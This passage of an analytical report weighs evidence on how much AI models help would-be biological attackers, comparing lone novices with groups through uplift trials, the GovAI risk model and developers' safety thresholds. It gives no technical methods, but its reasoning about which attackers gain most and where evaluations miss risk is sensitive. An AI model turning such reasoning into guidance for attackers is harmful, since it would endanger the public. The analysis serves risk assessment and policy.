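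Some of the skill was easier to learn by watching than by reading. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, as we would expect if the work depended on tacit knowledge. Inexperience with AI may also have played a part, since 40 percent of the people with AI never showed it a photograph of their work. However, those who used AI more did not do better at growing cells, so heavier use alone would not have closed the gap. During the trial, people with AI came to think it less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

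Counting only the people who finish a long task can also understate how much AI helped them. Suppose a task has five steps, and a novice has an 80 percent chance of passing each of the first four but only a 10 percent chance of passing the last. About 4 percent of novices will finish. If AI raises the chance of passing each of the first four steps to 90 percent but doesn't help with the last, just under 7 percent will finish. In a group of 77, that is an increase from about three people to five.

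Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, think it is falsely reassuring to treat the need for tacit knowledge as a reliable barrier. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist, evidently Breivik, who managed difficult chemistry. They argue that language models can put into words much of what makes such projects succeed.

The Active Site trial gives them some support. Its designers had expected growing cells to be hard, since people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the novices managed it even without AI. The other core tasks were harder than the designers had expected. Breivik is a less convincing example, because he still had to scale back his plan.

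Automation could narrow the difference between written and practical results. Chan and colleagues describe AI systems that have successfully directed laboratory robots. If robots did the manual work, the ability to write correct instructions would matter much more, and the computer-based studies would better predict what a novice could do. The novice would still need access to the robots, which an organization or a laboratory employee is more likely to have.

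### What small trials can and cannot exclude

Only nine of the 153 people in the Active Site trial finished the core tasks, too few to establish that AI does not help. The 95 percent interval for AI's effect on finishing runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the chance of success by three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, their trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting it.

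The trial does make very large effects unlikely for mid-2025 models used by people like these. At the top of the interval, about 17 percent of novices would have finished with AI, far below the 40 percent the researchers had planned for. The 17 percent also assumes that somebody else has paid for the laboratory.

RAND's exercise had even fewer data points, because each team produced only one plan. Its published scores are compatible with an average gain from AI of up to about 0.8 points on the nine-point scale. A gain of that size would not have made the plans good, but it is larger than the word "indistinguishable" might suggest.

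Zhang and colleagues note that some earlier trials had only eight to ten participants. Anthropic's trials found notable gains in novices' written plans for acquiring a biological weapon, which contributed to its decision to put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 in 2025. A company can sensibly take precautions on weak evidence of danger, but trials this small are a poor basis for reassurance. If ten novices all fail at a task, the true success rate could still be as high as 26 percent, since at that rate ten failures in a row would happen about one time in twenty.

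Controlled experiments can also miss rare successes, which matter because mass violence depends on unusual people. Suppose AI enabled one novice in a hundred to complete a task that none could complete before. A trial group of 77 would have only a 54 percent chance of including at least one such person. A change that small could matter a great deal across thousands of would-be attackers, but no trial of a few hundred people could measure it reliably.

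The participants differ from attackers in ways that could bias the results in either direction. They were paid, and their success would have harmed no one. A determined attacker might persist for longer than eight weeks and learn to use AI better. But most of the participants were students who kept attending, and the disturbed loner in Amodei's argument might not be so persistent. METR says nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effect in the real world.

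These experiments also go out of date quickly. Developers released four new frontier models while the Active Site trial was running, and models have improved greatly since. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to set up and run. METR proposes running large trials about twice a year, with quicker tests for each new model in between. If a trial then reveals a danger, the developer can tighten the safeguards.

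That remedy is not available for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall the copies. Reflection, an American AI company, released such a model in 2026. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates its effect on biological risk as "Limited", which means no material increase in danger compared with similar open models. This differs from a comparison with the internet alone, because a new model could add nothing to what its rivals offer even if all of them helped novices a great deal. Beam scored 48.5 percent on a molecular biology test, compared with a reference score of 33 percent for human experts, but the test measured the model's knowledge and not what a person could do with it.

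### Experts, teams and the missing comparison

Lone attackers are not all novices, and groups can recruit specialists, so the table sorts the experiments both by the participants' training and by whether they worked alone.

| | Individuals | Teams |
|---|---|---|
| Little training, written work | Zhang and colleagues; Gupta and colleagues | Three extra teams at RAND |
| Biological training, written work | OpenAI; Anthropic | RAND's 12 main teams |
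| Little training, laboratory work | Hong and colleagues | None |
| Biological training, laboratory work | None | None |

Half of the 100 participants in OpenAI's early test had doctorates in biology, and the other half were students. With GPT-4, the experts' accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, so this is only weak evidence that people who already know the subject get more from AI.

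Anthropic has since tested biologists with doctorates on written tasks, using much stronger models. Biologists using Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, did 1.97 times as well as those who had only the internet. In a 2026 test of a later model, biologists with AI earned 64 percent of the points, while those without it earned 37 percent. None of their plans was fully viable. Anthropic was testing its own products, but a large effect is unflattering for a company that has to show its models are safe.

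Whether novices or experts benefited more depends on the measure. Novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues more than tripled their accuracy, a larger proportional gain than that of Anthropic's expert biologists, who did not double their score. But the biologists gained 27 percentage points, compared with about 12 for the novices. The tests were too different to support a conclusion about novices and experts. Chan and colleagues warn against such direct comparisons and want future trials to report results separately for each level of expertise.

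RAND's three extra teams, all of which had AI, give early evidence on whether AI can replace a missing colleague. Two had operational experience but almost no knowledge of biology or language models, and their plans scored 2.12 and 1.25. A team with relevant biological experience but only the internet scored 3.57 on the same scenario. In those two teams, a 2023 chatbot did not make up for the lack of a biologist.

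But the third extra team also lacked biological experience, and its plan got the highest score, 5.24. Its members were skilled at using language models, but Mouton and colleagues attribute their success mainly to their careful reading of the scientific literature, not to the AI. The plan also skipped a review stage that lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. The people in a team seem to have mattered more than whether it had AI, but it is hard to conclude more from three extra teams.

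Chan and colleagues think lone attackers get mostly information and help with troubleshooting, while groups can turn the same information into practical capability by pooling skills and equipment. They expect states to gain less in proportion, because states start from a higher level, but perhaps more in absolute terms. This view is close to the complementarity hypothesis and fits what happened in Boko Haram. It is still a judgement, since they cite no trial that gave the same task to individuals and to groups.

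A researcher comparing how much AI helps individuals and teams would need to test each with and without AI, as the experiment at Procter & Gamble did. A similar trial with harmless laboratory work could test whether AI still helps individuals more when the work requires people to share equipment, divide practical jobs and correct one another's technique. It could also include teams that lack one specialist, to see whether AI makes up for the absence.

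Such a trial would be difficult to run. METR says that expert teams are harder to recruit than novices and that success is harder to define when the research is new, and it wants pilot studies to begin now. Even a trial of novice teams would need many people, because each team gives only one result. A trial with as many teams of three as Active Site had individuals would need 459 people. Testing whether AI helps teams more than individuals would require a still larger trial, because detecting a difference between two effects takes about four times as many results as detecting a single effect of the same size.

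## Risk models that weigh lone attackers against groups

Experiments can measure how much AI raises a novice's chance of finishing a task, but not how many people would attempt an attack or how many would die if one succeeded. Risk models combine all three. One of the most detailed models covers only lone attackers and very small cells, so it cannot show by itself whether AI helps them more than it helps organized groups. But the same calculation can be applied to groups, and the comparison then depends heavily on how many attempts each kind of attacker makes.

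### How the GovAI model works

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the yearly chance that a "lone wolf" makes a known virus, releases it and causes an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. The paper, written for the AI governance research organization GovAI, defines a lone wolf as one to five people acting without direction from an organization or a state, so the term covers autonomous cells as well as individuals.

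The model multiplies six factors. The first is the number of people in the world with a given level of education and enough money to equip a small laboratory. The second is the share of them who could make the virus in a working laboratory. The third is the share of those who would also get past the practical obstacles outside the laboratory, including the police, and the fourth is the share who would try in a given year. The fifth is the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, and the sixth is the number of deaths if it does. The table gives Righetti's central values for the first four factors, with their product in the last row.

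| | Biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus in a laboratory | 20% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Would also get past practical obstacles | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
| Chance of an attack per year | 0.59% | 0.16% | 0.03% |

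Together, the three groups have about a 0.8 percent chance of producing an attack each year. Righetti gives an attack a 20 percent chance of causing an epidemic, which makes the yearly chance of an epidemic about 0.15 percent. Based on natural epidemics, he estimates that one would kill about 2.5 million people.

Few of these factors have reliable statistics, so Righetti judged each one by comparing several kinds of evidence. He estimated, partly from historical cases, that about a third of attackers who put in a month of work would continue for three months, and 8 percent for a year. But most untrained people who might eventually succeed would need at least a year, so AI would have to shorten the work to a few months to help most of them.

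He estimated other factors from reference classes, which are sets of comparable events with known frequencies. To estimate how many attackers would get past the practical obstacles, he looked at plots against American presidents (2 of 32 injured the target), sophisticated robberies (18 of 23 succeeded), and individuals in the database of attempts to obtain CBRN weapons (26 percent succeeded). None of these is much like making a virus, but together they make some estimates look less plausible than others.

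The third kind of evidence is expert elicitation, or asking people for probabilities in a structured way. Righetti used a 2025 survey in which Williams and colleagues questioned 46 specialists and 22 "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records. Their answers about laboratory success differed by several orders of magnitude. He gave the survey less weight on questions of motive because he thought some of the answers were unreasonably high.

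### What drives the result

Righetti then asked what would happen if AI helped science and engineering graduates in two ways. It would raise the share who can make a virus in a laboratory within three months by ten percentage points, and it would help them write attack plans that experts would score 7 out of 9 on the scale from RAND's exercise. The Active Site trial found no increase in laboratory success from the models of mid-2025, although its margin of error just reaches a ten-point increase.

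| | Baseline | With AI that passes both tests |
|---|---|---|
| People able to make and use the virus | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Chance of an epidemic per year | 0.15% | 1.05% |
| Deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 |
| Reviewers' median chance per year | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Reviewers' median deaths per year | 2,000 | 8,000 |

These figures assume that developers add no new safeguards. Righetti values the 12,000 additional deaths at about $100 billion a year and thinks they would justify targeted precautions, though not an overreaction.

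AI also changes which people account for most of the risk. In the baseline, people with doctorates in biology account for about three-quarters of it, though they are less than a thousandth of the people in the model. With AI, their share falls to about a fifth, and science and engineering graduates account for about three-fifths. If these numbers are right, AI shifts the main concern about lone attackers from someone like Bruce Ivins, as the FBI described him, to a graduate who has never worked in a biology laboratory.

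In the second test, Righetti assumes that the share of people who get past practical obstacles is the same with AI as without it. He reasons that AI would improve people's plans, but that the additional people who reached this stage would be less able. His paper also gives three different figures for this share among people without doctorates: 50 percent in the text, 33 percent in the summary and 26 percent in the detailed tables.

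Motive has a much larger effect. Righetti assumes that if AI made success more likely, people without doctorates would become twice as likely to try. Without that assumption, the central values give a yearly chance of about 0.7 percent instead of 1.1 percent, so nearly half of the added risk comes from a change in motive, which no laboratory trial can test.

The factors interact strongly. If the laboratory success rate of science and engineering graduates rises to 10 percent and nothing else changes, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year. If their willingness to try alone rises to one in a million, expected deaths stay below 33,000 a year. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

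A third scenario adds AI that helps find more dangerous viruses. Righetti's estimate rises to 52,000 deaths a year because each successful attack does more damage, even though no more people become capable of one.

Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed Righetti's draft and gave their own values for every factor. Their medians were close to his, but this is weaker support than it looks because they had read the draft first. Some of their ranges did not overlap. The median range spanned about one order of magnitude for the number of people and three for deaths.

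The death figures may also understate expected harm. They are medians from Righetti's simulations, but expected harm is the average, which a few simulated combinations with enormous death tolls pull up. If the results are roughly log-normal, as such lopsided data often are, his baseline range of 146 to 35,000 deaths implies an average of about 8,000 a year instead of 2,000.

### Estimates for groups

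Righetti left groups out partly because he thinks AI would make less difference to them. Several of his sources suggest that trained individuals and moderately resourced groups might already be able to make such a virus, whereas novices mostly can't. He cites a 2024 assessment by Rose and colleagues, who drew on 12 independent experts. They gave novices a 0 to 5 percent chance of success, highly skilled individuals 55 to 75 percent, and "somewhat capable groups" 40 to 50 percent.

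Surprisingly, the groups score lower than the skilled individuals. A group's members may have less training, and having more of them does not make up for a missing specialist. Other authors rank them differently. Montague, another of Righetti's sources, thinks individuals and very small organizations lack the resources for such work and considers small organizations with an ideological motive the most relevant threat.

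Even if Rose and colleagues are right, a group that starts from a better position could still gain a lot. A group with a 45 percent chance of success could gain up to 55 points, and an increase to 60 percent would be a gain of 15 points, compared with ten in Righetti's scenario. The novice's gain would be larger only in proportion to the starting chance of success.

Too few biological attacks have succeeded to settle the question, but the attackers often had help from other people or an institution. In 1984 the Rajneeshee sect made 751 people in Oregon ill. Its medical corporation had a laboratory, and a nurse led the work. During the First World War, the physician Anton Dilger infected horses and mules bound for the Allied armies, with help from his brother, his sister and the German General Staff. Bruce Ivins, if he was responsible for the anthrax letters, worked alone but had access to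 an army laboratory.

The sect needed little expertise because it chose a method within its abilities. A militia in Minnesota in the 1990s and an Islamic State sympathizer in Cologne in 2018 each made a toxin without much training, but the authorities stopped them before they could use it. AI advice on the technical work would not have changed either outcome.

The survey by Williams and colleagues separates attackers by education. Righetti combines its median answers to calculate that people with biology doctorates have about an 11 percent chance of laboratory success, compared with 1 percent for science and engineering graduates. These estimates are useful for comparing experts with novices, but they don't show what either could do with an organization's support.

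### Added expected harm

A comparison of lone attackers with groups needs three numbers for each:

added expected harm = number of attempts × increase in chance of success × harm per success

The numbers in this table are invented. They show how the formula works and are not estimates of real attacks.

| | Lone attackers | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 100 | 2 |
| Chance of success without AI | 0.1% | 5% |
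| Chance of success with AI | 0.5% | 10% |
| Casualties per success | 50 | 500 |
| Added expected casualties | 20 | 50 |

AI makes lone attackers five times as likely to succeed and groups only twice as likely, but it adds far more expected casualties per group attempt (25) than per lone attempt (0.2). It therefore takes 125 lone attempts to add as many casualties as one group attempt. With two group attempts and 100 lone attempts, AI adds 50 expected casualties from groups and 20 from lone attackers. If there are 250 lone attempts instead, the two totals are equal, and if there are 300, lone attackers account for more of the added casualties, with 60.

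People who disagree about whether lone attackers or groups matter more may still agree about what AI can do. One person may think there are many more potential lone attackers than another does, and attack databases cannot show how many there are.

The formula holds the number of attempts and the harm per success fixed, but AI could change both. Suppose AI also led another 100 people to attempt a lone attack. With a 0.5 percent chance of success and 50 casualties per successful attack, the 200 attempts would cause an expected 50 casualties. The original 100 attempts would have caused 5 without AI, so AI would have added 45 instead of 20. It would also add 45 if there were still 100 attempts but attackers chose plans that harmed twice as many people. A trial that measures only the chance of success would miss either change.

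Harm per success also depends on the weapon. With guns or explosives, a group can usually do more damage because it has more people and equipment. A virus that spreads by itself could kill as many people no matter who released it, in which case the group loses most of its advantage in harm per success. Righetti uses the same death toll for every kind of attacker and the same chance that a release becomes an epidemic, although his reviewers mostly thought that chance would vary with the attacker's education. If they are right, skill affects the scale of the harm as well as the odds of success.

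### Why so few trained people attack

The most common objection to these models is that many people already have the skills, and almost none of them attack. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences a year, yet the 2001 anthrax letters remain the deadliest biological attack in modern American history. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, said that having the skills "doesn't necessarily translate to wanting to use a bioweapon". David Manheim, who works on catastrophic risks, said that most people are "busy" and don't want to commit terrorism.

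Giving more people the skills to attack should make attacks more frequent, even if a lack of motive is what keeps them rare. Righetti's model already accounts for this lack of motive, since it has 89,000 capable people and still produces less than one attack a century. If the tendency to attack stays the same and the number of capable people rises elevenfold, attacks should become about eleven times as frequent, though they may still be rare.

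Amodei and others reply that AI would reach different people, those who already want to kill but lack the skill. If they are right, the record of trained biologists is a poor guide to what such people would do if they gained the skill.

Amodei expects trained people to be less willing to kill, but Righetti assumes that biologists with doctorates are ten times as likely to attempt this kind of attack as science and engineering graduates, because they know it is an option and have a better chance of succeeding. If Righetti is right, skill and motive already coincide more often than Amodei believes, and AI multiplies the risk by less. With Righetti's rates, and no change in anyone's motives, AI raises the yearly chance of an epidemic a little more than fourfold. The increase would be nearly twelvefold if everyone in the model were equally likely to try, and larger still if trained people were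 the least likely to try, as Amodei expects.

The absence of attacks so far cannot settle this. If 89,000 people had been capable of such an attack for the past 20 years, and 1.7 in a million of them had been willing to carry one out each year, there would still be a one-in-twenty chance of seeing no attacks. That rate of willingness is about 20 times the average in Righetti's model. Twenty years without an attack are therefore compatible with much more or much less motive than he assumes.

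Public records may miss attempts too. For one well-known poison, they show about one American case every three years, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use it.

The reply also has a weakness, because people who want to kill don't necessarily want to do it with a disease. Transformer's article asks whether a typical American mass shooter, given the chance, would choose a biological weapon over a gun. Such a shooter already has a weapon that works. Most of the specialists Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated attackers than about novices, and thought AI was more likely to help a disgruntled virologist succeed than an untrained person. Batalis also pointed out that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, too few to show whether a lack of knowledge held other people back.

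The reply also applies less to groups than to lone attackers. An organization can already combine one person's motive with another's skill by recruiting, as Aum Shinrikyo did with its chemists. But recruitment is slow and risky and often fails, and Aum never found the right biologist. AI might help such a group by making one hard-to-recruit specialist unnecessary.

### Attacker types in developers' frameworks

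The major AI developers publish frameworks that define when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. These definitions mostly classify attackers by expertise or resources rather than by whether they act alone.

| | Less capable attackers | More capable attackers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "Novices" with a basic technical background, making known weapons | Experts developing highly dangerous new ones |
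| Anthropic | Individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds, making known weapons | A well-resourced team developing new ones |
| Google | Attackers with low to medium resources | No separate level |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process of making certain biological threats without human intervention. OpenAI still used these levels in 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in cyberattacks.

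AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the High threshold leaves unclear what share of novices a model would have to enable. This matters for the formula because helping one novice in a thousand adds much less expected harm than helping one in ten. Righetti's scenario is more precise, specifying an additional ten in every hundred graduates.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the clearest of the three about the number of people involved. Its first threshold covers "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as undergraduate science degrees. A model crosses the second if it could help a team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities develop a new weapon without having to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. According to Anthropic's version history, a 2025 version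 of the policy referred instead to "moderately resourced state programs".

At the second threshold, AI would take the place of a missing colleague in a team that already had money and trained staff, so the threshold is not clearly a case of either substitution or complementarity.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sorts attackers by resources instead of expertise. A model reaches its main CBRN threshold if it gives "low to medium resourced actors" enough uplift to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. Google thinks these attackers would probably get the most uplift. The threshold is close to the formula above, although Google does not publish the numbers needed to calculate it. In April 2026, Google added a lower level for attacks that would do significant but not severe harm, which could cover some of the less ambitious plots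 that lone attackers usually choose.

Expertise, resources and numbers can vary independently. According to the FBI, Ivins was an expert who acted alone. A militia without a scientist is a group of novices. Breivik had no technical education but enough money to rent a farm, while many students with excellent training have no money. A novice in OpenAI's sense could be any of these people except the experts, and could have the support of a large organization.

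Most tests of novices measure what one person can do, but a group of novices can make several attempts and needs only one to work. Suppose each novice has a 5 percent chance of completing a task and AI raises it to 10 percent. A novice working alone gains five percentage points. If ten members of a group try separately, the chance that at least one succeeds rises from about 40 percent to 65 percent, a gain of 25 points. The group's actual gain would probably be smaller, since people who share a laboratory and a chatbot tend to make the same mistakes. But a developer that tested only individuals would record the five-point gain and could miss most of how much the same model helps a group.
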